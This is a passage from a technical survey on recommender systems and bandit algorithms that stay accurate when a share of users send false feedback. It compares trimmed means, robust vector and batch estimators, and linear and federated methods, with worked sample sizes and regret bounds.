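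The σ_s² add up to about 1, so undoing the scaling and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality again gives a total error over all contexts of the same order, √(α/N). This error is at most ε after about α/ε² interactions per user, whatever the number of contexts. This requires about S·log(S)/α users. With α = 0.1, ε = 0.05 and S = 100 contexts, that is about 40 interactions per user and 4,600 users.

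Step 1 uses raw counts, which include false visits, but this does little harm. Suppose a context accounts for 1% of honest visits and all adversarial users always claim it, so its raw share is 10.9%. In 40 visits, an honest user enters it 0.4 times on average, while an adversarial user claims it 40 times. The estimator gives the adversarial users little weight, and since the system divides and later multiplies by the same σ_s, the estimated share is close to 1%.

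Estimating frequencies from users' visits is also the problem that Jain and Orlitsky solved, with contexts in place of words. Their method looks for a set of contexts that some users visit far more or far less often than the median user does. It then deletes users at random, with a higher probability for those who deviate more. In their analysis, each deleted user is adversarial with probability at least 95%. The method needs of order α²·log(1/α)/ε² interactions per user, or 9 instead of 40. The constant in their theorem is too large to guarantee such figures, but in simulations with up to 49% false batches, the method was nearly as accurate as an estimator given the list of false batches.

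### Algorithm 2: one policy from two estimators

The complete procedure is Algorithm 2 of Kwon and colleagues, which they call Robust Multi-task Contextual Bandits:

1. Sort the contexts by their estimated frequency and select the A most frequent ones, or all of them if S is at most A.
2. For each selected context, assign every user a random item.
3. When a user arrives in a selected context, show the item assigned to them for it. In any other context, draw a new random item at every visit.
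4. After N interactions per user, compute a trimmed mean for each item in each selected context, and estimate all the other contexts together with the robust estimator for vectors.
5. In every context, recommend the item with the highest estimate.

For the trimmed means here, the system divides each user's total reward in a context by all N of their interactions, rather than by their visits to that context as in the basic version. Even users who never entered the context then have a value, zero. The mean of this value is ν(s)μ(s,a) instead of μ(s,a), but ν(s) is the same for every item in a context, so it does not change the items' ranking. The rescaling by σ_s, which the procedure applies in both parts, does not change it either.

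The cut is at A contexts because, for up to A contexts, the loss bound with trimmed means is no larger than with the vector estimator. If m contexts together have a share p of the visits, they contribute at most √(mp) · √(α/N) to the loss with trimmed means and at most √(Ap) · √(α/N) with the vector estimator.

They also limit the error in each selected context separately, which the vector estimator does not. Only the rare contexts then lack a guarantee of their own.

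### The guarantee and the quantity K

Theorem 5.1 of the paper requires α to be below 1/3 and at least about SA·log(SA)/α users. With probability at least 2/3, the policy's loss is then at most of order K·√(α/N), where

K = √ν₁ + √ν₂ + … + √ν_A + √(A · (ν_{A+1} + … + ν_S))

and ν_j is the true share of the j-th most frequent context. (The paper writes K(B), with B for the system.) The square roots up to √ν_A come from the trimmed means. The last term comes from the vector estimator and depends only on the combined share of the remaining contexts, however many there are. If S is at most A, there are no remaining contexts and the last term is zero.

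Setting the loss equal to ε gives

N ≈ K² · α/ε².

Estimating the frequencies adds another α/ε². K² is always at least 1, so this never changes the order of magnitude.

In the running example, K² is 10, so the upper bound is the same 400 interactions per user as for trimmed means alone. Algorithm 2 selects all ten contexts here, so it does not need their frequencies and the operator can skip the first phase.

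With 100 contexts and ten items, the distribution of visits matters more. If all contexts are equally frequent, each has a share of 0.01, and

K = 10 × 0.1 + √(10 × 0.9) = 1 + 3 = 4.

If one context gets 90% of the visits and 99 others share the rest equally, K is about 2.2, the sum of 0.95 for the popular context, 0.29 for the next nine and 0.95 for the remaining 90. The data needed fall from 16α/ε² interactions to about 4.8α/ε². With α = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, that is a drop from 640 interactions to about 190.

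| Method (S = 100, A = 10) | Equal contexts | One context with 90% of visits |
|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean in every context | 100 units (4,000 interactions) | 16.8 units (670) |
| Vector estimator for all contexts | 10 units (400) | 10 units (400) |
| Algorithm 2 | 16 units (640) | 4.8 units (190) |

For equal contexts, the formula for Algorithm 2 gives a higher data requirement than the vector estimator alone, because it adds two separate errors. The difference means little, since K² can never exceed 2A and the theorem leaves out constants that could easily be larger than 2. The cut at A is not always the best one. In the second case, using a trimmed mean only for the popular context would need 3.8 units.

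The proof of the last term requires σ_s² to be at most about 2ν(s), but the paper proves only a lower limit on σ_s². The upper limit can fail because σ_s² includes false visits. If all false accounts claim rare contexts, they raise the combined σ_s² of these contexts by up to α. In the second case, the last term then rises from 0.95 to 1.35, and the data needed rises from 4.8 to 6.7 units. The other terms stay the same because σ_s cancels out of the error of a trimmed mean.

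### Power laws and real search data

Kwon and colleagues also consider contexts whose frequencies follow a power law, with ν_j proportional to 1/j^(1+γ) and γ > 0. If γ is below 1, K² is of order min(S,A)^(1−γ). If γ is at least 1, N is of order α/ε² up to logarithmic factors, regardless of the number of contexts and items.

The following values of K² come from the formula for two table sizes, without the inflated counts just described.

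| Exponent | K² for S = 100, A = 10 | K² for S = 10,000, A = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (equal contexts) | 16 | 120 |
| 0.77 | 19 | 175 |
| 1 | 18 | 164 |
| 1.5 | 14 | 70 |
| 2 | 9 | 23 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 |

At an exponent of 2, K² still grows with the square of log A, so the larger table needs 2.5 times as much data. At exponents of 1 or less, the popular contexts do not reduce the amount of data needed.

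Search keywords do seem to follow power laws. According to *On the Estimation and Use of Statistical Modelling in Information Retrieval* (2019), Petersen, Simonsen and Lioma compared the power law with 15 other distributions and found that it described query frequencies best. But the measured exponents are much too low. In *Estimating the Total Volume of Queries to a Search Engine* (2022), Lillo and Ruggieri used estimated frequencies of Google searches for Italian recipes in 2017 and found an exponent of 0.77 for the 1,725 most popular queries. *On the universality of rank distributions of website popularity* lists published exponents between 0.60 and 1.03 for visits to web pages.

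An operator who looks up such exponents should check which distribution they describe. Some papers report the exponent for the number of queries that people searched exactly v times. Lillo and Ruggieri note that an exponent of x in that sense corresponds to 1/(x−1) for the ranking used here, so a published value of 2.3 becomes about 0.77. An operator who mistook 2.3 for the ranking exponent would wrongly conclude that the distribution is steep enough to make the size of the table irrelevant.

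The factor min(S,A) is therefore likely to remain for a system that uses individual search keywords as contexts. Broader contexts, such as a handful of product categories, may be more concentrated, but the operator would have to measure whether they are.

### Which estimator to use

The number of users often determines the choice between trimmed means and the vector estimator, regardless of how visits are distributed. With α = 0.1, 100 contexts and ten items, trimmed means need about A·log(SA)/α = 690 users, and the vector estimator needs about SA·log(SA)/α = 69,000. With 10,000 contexts and 100 items, the vector estimator would need about 140 million users.

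The operator can sometimes avoid the vector estimator by not learning recommendations for the rarest contexts. If rewards are clicks and these contexts together make up a share p of visits, showing the same default item in all of them loses at most p clicks per recommendation on average. With an exponent of 2, the 100 most frequent of 10,000 contexts receive 99.4% of visits, so the loss from the rest is at most 0.006 clicks per recommendation. Trimmed means for those 100 contexts need only about 9,000 to 14,000 users, depending on whether the logarithm is of the number of these contexts or of all contexts.

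If there are somewhat too few users for the vector estimator, replacing α with SA/L gives a rough estimate of the number of interactions needed per user. With 5,000 users, 100 contexts and ten items, SA/L is 0.2, which doubles the number to 800. That is still far below the 4,000 needed for trimmed means in equally frequent contexts, but no theorem covers this estimate, and it only makes sense when SA/L is below about a third.

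In the table below, costs are again in units of α/ε², and all user numbers are orders of magnitude.

| Contexts and items | Distribution of visits ν | Users L | Method | Interactions per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S ≤ A | any | at least A·log(SA)/α | trimmed mean in every context | (Σ√ν)², at most S |
| S > A | at most A contexts have nearly all visits, and the share of the rest is well below ε | at least A·log(SA)/α | trimmed mean in the frequent contexts, default item elsewhere | (Σ√ν over the frequent contexts)², at most A |
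| S > A | a few contexts dominate, but the rest matter | at least SA·log(SA)/α | Algorithm 2 | K² |
| S > A | roughly equal, or a power law with an exponent of 1 or less | at least SA·log(SA)/α | vector estimator for all contexts, rescaled by frequency | A |
| S > A | the rare contexts matter | enough for trimmed means but far too few for the vector estimator | trimmed mean in every context | (Σ√ν)², at most S |

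## How close the defences come to the limit

When contexts are equally frequent, Kwon and colleagues prove that about min(S,A)·α²/ε² interactions per user are necessary and about min(S,A)·α/ε² are enough. The bounds differ by a factor of 1/α. In the running example they are 40 and 400 interactions, so a better defence might cut the learning period from 20 days to two. If 1% of users were adversarial, the bounds would differ by a factor of 100.

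Kwon and colleagues attribute the gap to the noise. Their lower bound uses clicks, while their defences must work for any reward with variance at most 1, including rare and very large ones. They suggest that closing the gap for sub-Gaussian rewards, whose extreme values are at least as rare as under a normal distribution, may require new estimators. The paper does not develop this idea, but one can check much of it by calculation.

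### Clicks with few contexts

With a single context, each user sees one item N times, and an honest user's click rate has a standard deviation of at most 1/(2√N) and light tails. For light-tailed values with standard deviation σ, the trimmed mean has an error of order σα√log(1/α), according to De Juan and Mazuelas. The error for clicks is therefore of order α√(log(1/α)/N), and it falls below ε when

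N ≈ α² · log(1/α)/ε².

This exceeds the lower bound only by a factor of log(1/α), which is 2.3 at α = 0.1. Jain and Orlitsky's theorem on learning distributions gives the same order when applied to a distribution over two outcomes, click and no click.

The higher accuracy requires more users. The sampling error in each item's group must be below α/√N instead of √(α/N), which takes about A·log(A)/α² users in total. With ten items and α = 0.1, that is about 2,300 users instead of 230.

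The constants are also moderate. With two items whose honest click rates are 0.525 and 0.475, α = 0.1 and unlimited users, no method can find the better item from eight or fewer interactions per user, according to the exact calculation for the lower bound. A trimmed mean that discards 10% at each end finds it once each user has about 19 interactions, whatever the adversarial users report. The guarantee for bounded variance suggested that 160 would be needed.

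When S is at most A, the same reasoning applies to each context separately. Each user then needs N ≈ S·α²·log(1/α)/ε² interactions, with about A·log(SA)/α² users. In the running example, this is 92 interactions per user and 4,600 users. The operator uses the same trimmed mean as before but, knowing that the rewards are clicks, can stop collecting data sooner.

### Rare, large rewards

If only the variance of the rewards is known, no method can avoid the factor α. Adversarial users can hide a reward of √(N/α) that occurs with probability α/N, because only about a share α of honest users receive it in N interactions. The earlier example of a purchase worth 20 in one showing out of 400 is the case α = 0.1 and N = 40. In general, the reward has variance below 1 and mean √(α/N), so any method needs at least about α/ε² interactions per user to detect a gap of ε. The trimmed mean needs no more than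 that, up to a constant factor.

A variant of this attack works with many contexts. Suppose each showing of an item has probability ε² of causing a loss of 1/ε, such as a costly return, except that honest users never return the best item for their context. With ε = 0.05, that is a loss of 20 in one showing out of 400 on average. The best item is then better than the others by exactly ε. Adversarial users return it just often enough to make it look like every other item. This works until some user has seen best items more than about α/ε² times, because up to that point at most a share α of users would have returned any of those items if they had been ordinary.

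In the proof of the lower bound, α/ε² then replaces α²/ε². The argument about lucky guesses adds the factor min(S,A) as before, with the same small loss in the exponent and similar conditions on the size of the table. Kwon and colleagues do not give this version of the proof. If it is right, their defences are close to the best possible for rewards with bounded variance, and only lighter-tailed rewards leave room for improvement.

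An operator can sometimes choose the kind of reward. A shop that records whether a user bought something, instead of how much they spent, gets a light-tailed reward and can learn from less data. This only helps if the items that sell most often are also the ones the shop wants to recommend.

### Learning from batches of data

The remaining case is click data with more contexts than items. Users then rarely return to the same context, so a method has to use each user's whole record. The batch model of Qiao and Valiant, applied to a distribution over k symbols, covers this kind of problem. They left open whether an efficient algorithm could reach the best possible accuracy. One of their algorithms estimates the probability of all 2ᵏ subsets of the symbols.

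Jain and Orlitsky's efficient algorithm, described earlier for context frequencies, deletes users at random, with probabilities that depend on how far they are from the median user. For a given set of symbols, a user whose share of draws is within about 3√(log(16/α)/N) of the median gets a score of zero, and anyone further away gets the squared difference. The algorithm deletes users until the total score for the set is acceptable. Once it finds no more suspicious sets, it averages the remaining users' batches.

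The difficult part is finding a suspicious set without checking all 2ᵏ sets. The algorithm uses the fact that the mean of such data determines its variance. If honest draws fall into a set with probability p, the honest users' shares have variance p(1−p)/N. The algorithm computes the covariance matrix of the users' records and subtracts the matrix that their average record implies. A known approximation method then finds a set whose discrepancy is at least 56% of the largest discrepancy.

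In the simulations, the algorithm ran in a fraction of a second on a laptop. The most harmful false batches came from distributions at an intermediate distance from the true one. The algorithm easily removed batches from very different distributions, and batches from very similar ones did little damage.

To apply this to a recommender, the operator can show random items and treat each interaction as one symbol, the triple of context, item and reward. When the reward is click or no click, there are 2SA possible triples. In each context, the system then recommends the item whose triple with a click has the highest estimated probability.

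The probability of such a triple is ν(s)μ(s,a)/A, because the system shows each item in one of A cases. An error in the probabilities therefore becomes A times as large when converted back into click rates. The errors for all triples add up to order α√(log(1/α)/N), so the average loss is at most of order A times that. This gives

N ≈ A² · α² · log(1/α)/ε².

This bound is calculated from Jain and Orlitsky's theorem and omits a large constant. It does not depend on the number of contexts or their frequencies. It is lower than the vector estimator's αA/ε² when Aα·log(1/α) is less than 1, which holds for up to four items at α = 0.1, 21 at α = 0.01 and 144 at α = 0.001.

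The method needs about 2SA/(α²·log(1/α)) users. With 1,000 contexts and five items, that is about 430,000 users at α = 0.1, roughly the same as the vector estimator needs. At α = 0.01, the method needs 22 million users, compared with 4.3 million for the vector estimator.

The constants in the proof are too large for practical use. At N = 200 and α = 0.1, a user's share counts as suspicious only if it differs from the median by at least 0.48. With five items, an honest user who clicks half the time clicks on a given policy's items in about 10% of all interactions. An adversarial user who always clicks on those items does so in about 20%, because the system shows them only a fifth of the time. This difference of about 0.1 is well below the threshold, so the score for this set would be zero. Jain and Orlitsky chose the parameters for their experiments by simulation, and an operator would have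 to do the same.

Later work needs fewer batches because it protects fewer sets. *A General Method for Robust Learning from Batches* (Jain and Orlitsky, 2020) reaches the same accuracy for any chosen family of sets, with a number of batches that depends on the family's VC dimension, the size of the largest group of symbols from which sets in the family can pick out every possible combination. A recommender only needs the sets that correspond to policies, each of which contains one item with a click for each context. The VC dimension of this family is S, so the number of users no longer grows with A, but N stays the same. The theorem doesn't provide an efficient algorithm for families in general, though the paper gives one for sets made up of a limited number of intervals on a line.

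Chen, Li and Moitra (2019), in *Efficiently Learning Structured Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, had already shown that knowing the shape of a distribution can greatly reduce the number of batches needed. Their example is a demand curve over increasing prices, whereas contexts and items usually have no such natural order.

### Why a better vector estimator is not enough

Another approach is to keep the vector estimator's setup, with one vector of d = SA entries per user, and replace the estimator with one that exploits light tails. Diakonikolas, Hopkins and colleagues (2024), in *SoS Certifiability of Subgaussian Distributions and its Algorithmic Applications*, provide an estimator of the kind that Kwon and colleagues asked for. It works for every sub-Gaussian distribution, even if the covariance is unknown, and its error is at most of order

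s · √t · α^(1−1/t).

Here s measures how heavy the tails are along the worst direction, and the operator can set t to any power of two. With t = 2 the error is of order √α, which was the best that efficient methods could guarantee for sub-Gaussian distributions in general. With t = 4 it is of order α^(3/4).

The number of vectors needed grows like a power of dᵗ. For vectors with d = 5,000 entries and t = 4, dᵗ is about 6 × 10¹⁴. Diakonikolas and colleagues cite evidence that no efficient method can avoid this kind of growth for sub-Gaussian data in general. They leave open whether an error of order α^(3/4) is possible with about d² vectors and nearly linear running time.

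A recommender's vectors also have unsuitable tails. In the example with 1,000 contexts, five items and 200 interactions per user, each click adds 25 to an entry whose standard deviation is only about 3.5 if honest users click half the time. But a sub-Gaussian bound must also cover the unlikely case where all 200 interactions are clicks on the same item in the same context, which raises s above 50. Even an error of sα would then be more than 5, while the guarantee based on variance alone gives 1.6.

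Diakonikolas and colleagues also use a condition that compares the tails in each direction with the standard deviation in that direction. They point out that binary events violate this condition as the events become rarer, and clicks on a particular item in a particular context are very rare. *SoS Certificates for Sparse Singular Values and Their Applications* (2024) relies on the same condition for data with unknown covariance.

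Knowing the covariance would not solve the problem either. *Fast Algorithms for Sparse PCA and Robust Sparse Estimation* (2026) gets below an error of √α for sub-Gaussian vectors whose variance is exactly 1 in every direction. Its filter runs until the largest variance it can find is only slightly above 1, so it detects much milder attacks. An operator could calculate the covariance of clicks from the mean, as in Jain and Orlitsky's algorithm, but the click vectors would still have heavy tails.

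No estimator can do much better for such vectors when error is measured as the distance between the estimated table and the true one. Take one item in each of five contexts. If honest users click on these items half the time, 9.5% of them do so at least once in 200 interactions. With α = 0.1, adversarial users can therefore hide whether honest users click on these items half the time or never. The two possible tables are 1.1 apart, so any estimate is at least 0.55 away from one of them. In general, as long as N is below about αSA, adversarial users can hide a distance of order √(αSA/N), the same order as the guarantee of Kwon and colleagues.

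However, the attack reduces the average number of clicks per recommendation by at most 0.0025, because it affects only five of the 1,000 contexts. A method with a better dependence on α therefore has to control the values of policies directly, rather than the distance between tables.

### Trying every policy on the same data

Such a method exists if computing time is unlimited. The system shows random items and then evaluates every possible policy on the same records. A user's score for a policy is A times the share of their interactions in which the system showed the policy's item and the user clicked on it. An honest user's score is correct on average and has a standard deviation of at most √(A/N). The system chooses the policy with the highest trimmed mean of user scores.

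Because the scores have sufficiently light tails when ε is below α, the error is of order α√(A·log(1/α)/N). Solving for N gives

N ≈ A · α² · log(1/α)/ε²,

which again matches the lower bound up to the factor log(1/α). All Aˢ estimates have to be accurate at once, but this takes only about S·log(A)/α² users, or 160,000 in the example, because every user's record counts towards every policy.

The following table compares the requirements for 1,000 contexts and five items. The figures are for click feedback, equally frequent contexts and a tolerated loss of half the share of corrupted users, and they leave out constants.

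| Interactions per user | α = 0.1, ε = 0.05 | α = 0.02, ε = 0.01 | α = 0.01, ε = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Every policy, unlimited computing time | 46 | 78 | 92 |
| Batch estimator | 230 | 390 | 460 |
| Vector estimator | 200 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

With only five items and 1,000 contexts, there are already about 10⁶⁹⁹ policies, so nobody can carry out this search directly. The calculation still shows that with click data, the obstacle is computing time, because the data contain enough information.

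The batch estimator is efficient but needs A times as many interactions as the search over policies. Its thresholds must work for sets that contain half of all draws, whereas an honest user's clicks on a policy's items make up at most about 1/A of their interactions and so vary less. Chen and colleagues describe a framework that lets one choose which sets an estimator protects, and they name finding other useful choices as their main open question. The sets that correspond to policies would be a natural candidate.

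None of these papers gives an efficient method that reaches the lower bound when there are many items and even more contexts. With 1,000 contexts, 100 items, α = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the lower bound is 400 interactions per user, and the search over all policies would need about 920. The vector estimator needs 4,000, and the batch estimator needs 92,000.

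## Learning while serving users: regret with adversarial participants

The defences so far choose a policy after N interactions with each user and give no guarantee about performance during those interactions. In the running example, the system makes about 400 random recommendations to each user. If the best item in each context has a click probability 0.3 higher than each of the others, as in the synthetic experiments of Kwon and colleagues, choosing randomly among ten items loses an average of 0.27 clicks per recommendation. The system therefore loses an average of about 108 clicks per user before it starts to use what it has learned.

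A live service has to count the reward it loses while learning, so it should be judged by its regret, which is the total of these losses. A common way to keep regret low is to stop showing an item once the data rule it out. Exploration then loses less reward over time, because only good items remain. But if false reports cause the service to drop a good item, that item stays out, as can also happen with pooling. Safe elimination therefore requires a limit on how far false reports can move each item's estimated reward.

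### Eliminating items when contexts are few

The trimmed mean comes with such a limit. Kwon and colleagues note that when S is at most A, the system can combine it with successive elimination, in rounds of increasing precision. They do not spell out the algorithm, but in each context it could work like this:

1. Start with all items and a coarse accuracy ε.
2. Divide the users at random among the remaining items, and show each user only their own item until the trimmed means are accurate to within ε.
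3. Remove every item whose trimmed mean is more than 2ε below the highest.
4. Halve ε and go back to step 2.

The best item survives every round, because its estimate is at most ε too low and any other item's is at most ε too high. Every other surviving item is at most 4ε worse than the best. Each round takes four times as many interactions as the one before, but the maximum loss per interaction is halved.

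For equally frequent contexts and T recommendations per user, this adds up to a regret of order √(αST) when the rewards are assumed only to have bounded variance. A system that first explores and then fixes its policy has regret of order (αS)^(1/3) · T^(2/3), even with the best possible length for the exploration phase. In the running example, over a year of 20 recommendations a day, these formulas give about 85 lost clicks per user for the first and 380 for the second, ignoring constants.

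### Separate explorers when contexts are many

The vector estimator limits only the total error over the table, so to eliminate an item safely, the system would have to assume that the entire error, of order √(αSA/N), falls on that item's entry. With 1,000 contexts, five items, α = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, getting this error below ε takes 200,000 interactions per user. Learning a policy that is good on average takes only 200, and even separate trimmed means take only 40,000.

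Kwon and colleagues suggest dividing the users instead. About 1/√S of them explore by seeing random items, while everyone else gets recommendations from the policy learned in the previous round. With S = 1,000 contexts, about 3% of users explore. If the best of the five items leads by 0.3, an explorer loses 0.24 clicks per recommendation, but the average loss over all users is less than 0.008. That average does not shrink over time unless the operator reduces exploration.

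Kwon and colleagues state that this takes on the order of S^(3/2)·A users, which is about 160,000 here, of whom 5,000 would be explorers. The guarantee for the vector estimator also contains the factor log(SA)/α. With this factor, the system would need about 430,000 explorers and more than 13 million users in total. The explorers also take on the regret of exploring for everyone else, although the operator can spread it by drawing new explorers in each round. Kwon and colleagues leave open whether any algorithm can keep regret low for every user.

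### Sharing a linear model

A system that knows the features of its items can use the rewards from one item to estimate the rewards of others. *Collaborative Linear Bandits with Adversarial Agents* (Mitra, Adibi and colleagues, 2022) describes each item by d known features, such as price or length. An item's mean reward is a weighted sum of these features, with d unknown weights that are the same for all honest users. Each of the M users (L in the earlier formulas) receives T recommendations, and a share α of the users, below 1/2, is adversarial. The noise in honest rewards is Gaussian with variance 1.

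Their algorithm, RCLB, also eliminates items in phases. In each phase it aims for a precision ε, which starts at 1/2 and halves every time:

1. **Choose which items to show.** The server computes an experimental design, a small set of items with a frequency for each, chosen so that the results predict the rewards of all remaining items as precisely as possible.
2. **Divide the work.** Reaching precision ε takes about d/ε² observations in total, up to a logarithm. The server splits them equally, so every user sees each design item equally often, and at least once.
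3. **Estimate the weights for each user.** An ordinary least-squares fit to a user's own rewards gives that user's estimate of the d weights. Adversarial users can submit any numbers they like.
4. **Predict and take medians.** For every remaining item, the server uses each user's weights to predict the reward, and takes the median of the M predictions.
5. **Eliminate.** The server removes every item whose median is more than 2γ below the highest, where γ is proportional to (1 + α√M)·ε.

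A classical theorem by Kiefer and Wolfowitz guarantees a good design with at most d(d+1)/2 items. With five features (d = 5), that is at most 15 items, however large the catalogue. RCLB uses an approximate design, which is easier to compute but may contain more items.

For step 4, suppose an item has the features 0.6 and 0.8, and one user's estimated weights are 0.5 and 0.2. That user's predicted reward for the item is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.46, even if the user has never seen it.

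The width γ in step 5 covers both random error and the shift that adversarial users can cause. Each user supplies only 1/M of the data, so a single user's prediction has an error of about √M·ε. Taking the median over M users reduces the random error to ε, but adversarial users can shift the median by about α times the spread of the honest predictions, which is α√M·ε. With M = 10,000 and α = 0.05, γ is six times as wide as it would be without adversarial users. The interval must be this wide to avoid the risk of eliminating the best item, but widening it further would keep poor items for longer than necessary.

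### The regret of each honest user

With high probability, an item that is still in use is worse than the best by at most 8γ. From one phase to the next, this limit halves while the number of rounds quadruples, so the possible loss doubles and the last phase dominates. That phase takes about d/(Mε²) rounds per user. It has to fit into T rounds, so 1/ε is at most about √(MT/d). Multiplying the length of the phase by γ gives a regret per honest user of order

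(α + 1/√M) · √(dT),

up to logarithmic factors. This is the main theorem of Mitra and colleagues.

A user learning alone has regret of order √(dT), and sharing multiplies this by a factor. With M = 10,000 and α = 0.05, the factor is 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.06, so regret falls about 17-fold. For five features and 50,000 rounds, it would drop from about 500 to 30. The following table gives the reduction for other cases.

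| Users M | α = 0.01 | α = 0.05 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| 400 | 17 | 10 | 7 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 17 | 9 |
| unlimited | 100 | 20 | 10 |

Beyond about 1/α² users, the corrupted share matters more than the number of users.

The theorem also assumes that T is at least Md. With 10,000 users and five features, that means 50,000 recommendations per user, or almost seven years at 20 a day. The condition comes from step 2, which shows every user every design item at least once in every phase. With many users and a short horizon, these compulsory showings add more regret than they save by reducing uncertainty. An operator can avoid most of this problem by dividing the users at random into smaller groups that learn separately. Over one year, groups of 1,460 users satisfy the condition, and regret still falls by a factor of about 13.

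The median relies on the Gaussian noise, which makes each honest user's prediction symmetric around the true value. As with tables, the median can fail when clicks are rare, especially in the early phases, when each user may see an item only once. A system that learns from clicks would therefore need longer early phases, so that each user's estimate averages over many showings.

Mitra and colleagues tested RCLB on artificial data with 50 items and five features. In one attack, adversarial users lowered high rewards by 5 and raised low ones by 5. With 10% of users doing this, a version of RCLB that used the mean instead of the median kept losing reward at a constant rate. RCLB's regret stayed close to what the mean-based version had without an attack. In a second attack, the adversarial users submitted weights that made the average over all users the opposite of the true weights, so that the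 worst items looked best. RCLB withstood this too. With 100 users and α = 0.1, its regret was also considerably lower than that of a user learning alone. The attackers in these tests followed fixed rules, which makes them weaker than the attackers in the theorem.

### Why the median comes after the prediction

It may seem more natural to combine the users' weights into one robust estimate and then use it to predict every item's reward. Mitra and colleagues worked out what this would guarantee. Even the best robust estimators for Gaussian vectors have a random error of order √(d/M), because they have to be accurate in all d directions at once. The regret is then of order

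(α√log(1/α) + √(d/M)) · √(dT).

With 100 features, M = 10,000 and α = 0.05, the factor in front is 0.19 instead of 0.06.

A prediction for one item depends on only one direction, given by the item's features. RCLB therefore solves a separate one-dimensional problem for each item, with random error of only order 1/√M. Requiring all K predictions to be accurate at once adds only a logarithm of K.

A third option is to take the median of the raw rewards for each design item and fit a single set of weights to these medians. This has a worse guarantee still, because the errors of the medians are not known to be independent and the proof must allow for them all pointing in the same direction. That multiplies both terms by √d, which in the example raises 0.06 to 0.6 and removes most of the benefit of sharing. Mitra and colleagues do not rule out that a better analysis would give a lower figure.

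### A loss that more users cannot remove

RCLB's regret bound contains the term α√(dT) however many users take part. Mitra and colleagues prove that regret of order α√T is unavoidable. Their proof uses two items and two versions of the honest population. Item 1 has the same mean reward in both versions. Item 2 is slightly worse than item 1 in the first version and slightly better in the second.

Adversarial users report honestly on item 1. For item 2, they report rewards from lists drawn in advance, as in the limits for clicks. With T Gaussian rewards per user, such lists can make the two versions look identical even though item 2's mean differs between them by at least 2α/√T. Item 1's mean is halfway between item 2's two means, so each wrong choice adds at least α/√T to the regret.

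The server sees the same distribution of data in both versions, so on average it shows item 1 equally often, say in x of the T rounds. The regret is then at least (T − x)·α/√T in the first version and x·α/√T in the second. The two add up to α√T, so at least one of them is α√T/2 or more. (The proof in the paper takes a slightly different route and arrives at α√T/8.)

Without user identifiers, the unavoidable loss was of order αT, which is a constant amount per recommendation. Identifiers make this amount shrink as users return. The result also agrees with the earlier limit on N, because an average loss of α/√T falls below ε once T exceeds α²/ε².

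The theorem covers only policies that show all users the same item in each round, as the paper's algorithms do. This restriction seems to matter little if the server cannot tell who is honest. Even when users see different items, item 1 gets the same average share of all showings in both versions. Adversarial users receive only a share α of these showings, so the bound for honest users shrinks by about 5% when α = 0.05.

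Mitra and colleagues leave open whether the factor √d in α√(dT) is necessary, since two items are too few to show the effect of many features. The answer may well depend on whether everyone has to see the same item. A table with one context and A items is a linear model with d = A. If each user sees only one item at a time and the rewards have light tails, the trimmed mean's error for every item is of order α√(log(1/α)/N), whatever the number of items. With enough users, elimination would then give a regret of order α√(T·log(1/α)), without the factor √d. If everyone has to see the same item, each user's rounds are spread over all A items, so the record for any one item is shorter and adversarial users can hide a larger reward gap in it.

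### Curved responses and changing contexts

Click probabilities are rarely a weighted sum of features, because a sum can fall below 0 or rise above 1. Generalized linear models pass the sum through a fixed curve, such as the S-shaped curve of logistic regression. The curve makes it hard to take a median for each item, so Mitra and colleagues instead use a robust estimate of the weights. This method requires α below about 0.28, and its regret is the larger one given above for that approach, multiplied by the ratio of the curve's steepest slope to its flattest. They count the steepest slope as at least 1, so the ratio is about 100 for a logistic curve and click rates down to 1%. They still assume Gaussian noise, so the theorem does not strictly apply to clicks.

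A second extension lets the features of every item change from round to round, as when the articles on a front page change during the day. In each round, the server goes through a series of increasingly strict checks. If it is too uncertain about some item, it shows that item to everyone. If it is certain enough about all of them, it removes those that are clearly worse and applies the next check. Once the remaining uncertainty is negligible, it shows the item with the highest plausible reward. The predictions are again medians over users, and the regret is of the same order as before. The proof does not assume that T is at least Md, but the server has to collect every user's reward in every round. With RCLB, users need to report to the server only once per phase, and the number of phases grows like log(MT).

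In this extension, all users face the same features and receive the same item at any given time, and adversarial users cannot influence the features. This fits a front page that is the same for everyone, but not a search engine, where each user arrives with their own keyword and a false account can claim any keyword.

### Comparison with the results for tables

Treated as a linear model, a table of contexts and items has d = SA. In the version with changing features, the average loss falls below ε when

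T ≈ (α + 1/√M)² · SA/ε².

In the running example, this is about 480 rounds. The trimmed mean needs 400 interactions per user for rewards with bounded variance and about 92 for clicks. With 1,000 contexts, five items and 430,000 users, the formula gives about 20,000 rounds, while the vector estimator needs 200 interactions. The linear method is at a disadvantage here because it shows everyone the same item in the same context, whereas Kwon and colleagues' methods let different users try different items.

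The linear method becomes attractive when a few features are enough. If 20 features described all 5,000 entries of that table, the formula would give about 80 rounds. All these figures leave out constants and logarithms, which are large in the proofs. The two lines of work also rest on different assumptions:

| | Kwon and colleagues | Mitra and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of items | none | features that determine the mean rewards exactly |
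| Noise in honest rewards | variance at most 1 | Gaussian |
| Context | each user's own, and adversarial users can lie about it | the same for all users, outside the adversaries' control |
| Items shown | can differ between users | the same for all users |
| Measure | interactions before the policy is fixed | reward lost over T rounds |

### Federated and decentralised versions

In federated learning, each user's data stay on their own device, and a server receives only summaries. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Linear Bandits* (Jadbabaie, Li and colleagues, 2022) studies this setting for a linear model in which each device has its own changing set of items to choose from. ("Byzantine" participants are those who may behave arbitrarily.) This is closer to a recommender with personal contexts, although the item sets of honest devices must all come from the same distribution in each round. Each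 device keeps a summary of which features it has shown and what rewards followed. The server combines these summaries about √T times in T rounds by taking their geometric median.

The regret per device is of order d·T^(3/4), as long as fewer than half of the devices are ever corrupted. The operator does not need to know α to run the basic version. A device that is never attacked would have a better guarantee if it learned alone, because its regret would then grow as √T rather than T^(3/4). With T = 10,000, √T is 100 and T^(3/4) is 1,000. Federation helps devices that are attacked some of the time. Jadbabaie and colleagues count the regret of such a device only in rounds when it is not under attack, and prove that without communication the total regret can grow in proportion to T. If the operator knows an upper limit on α, a variant based on the median-of-means has a regret between √T and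 T^(3/4), depending on that limit. This variant also adds noise to the summaries so that the results reveal little about any one device.

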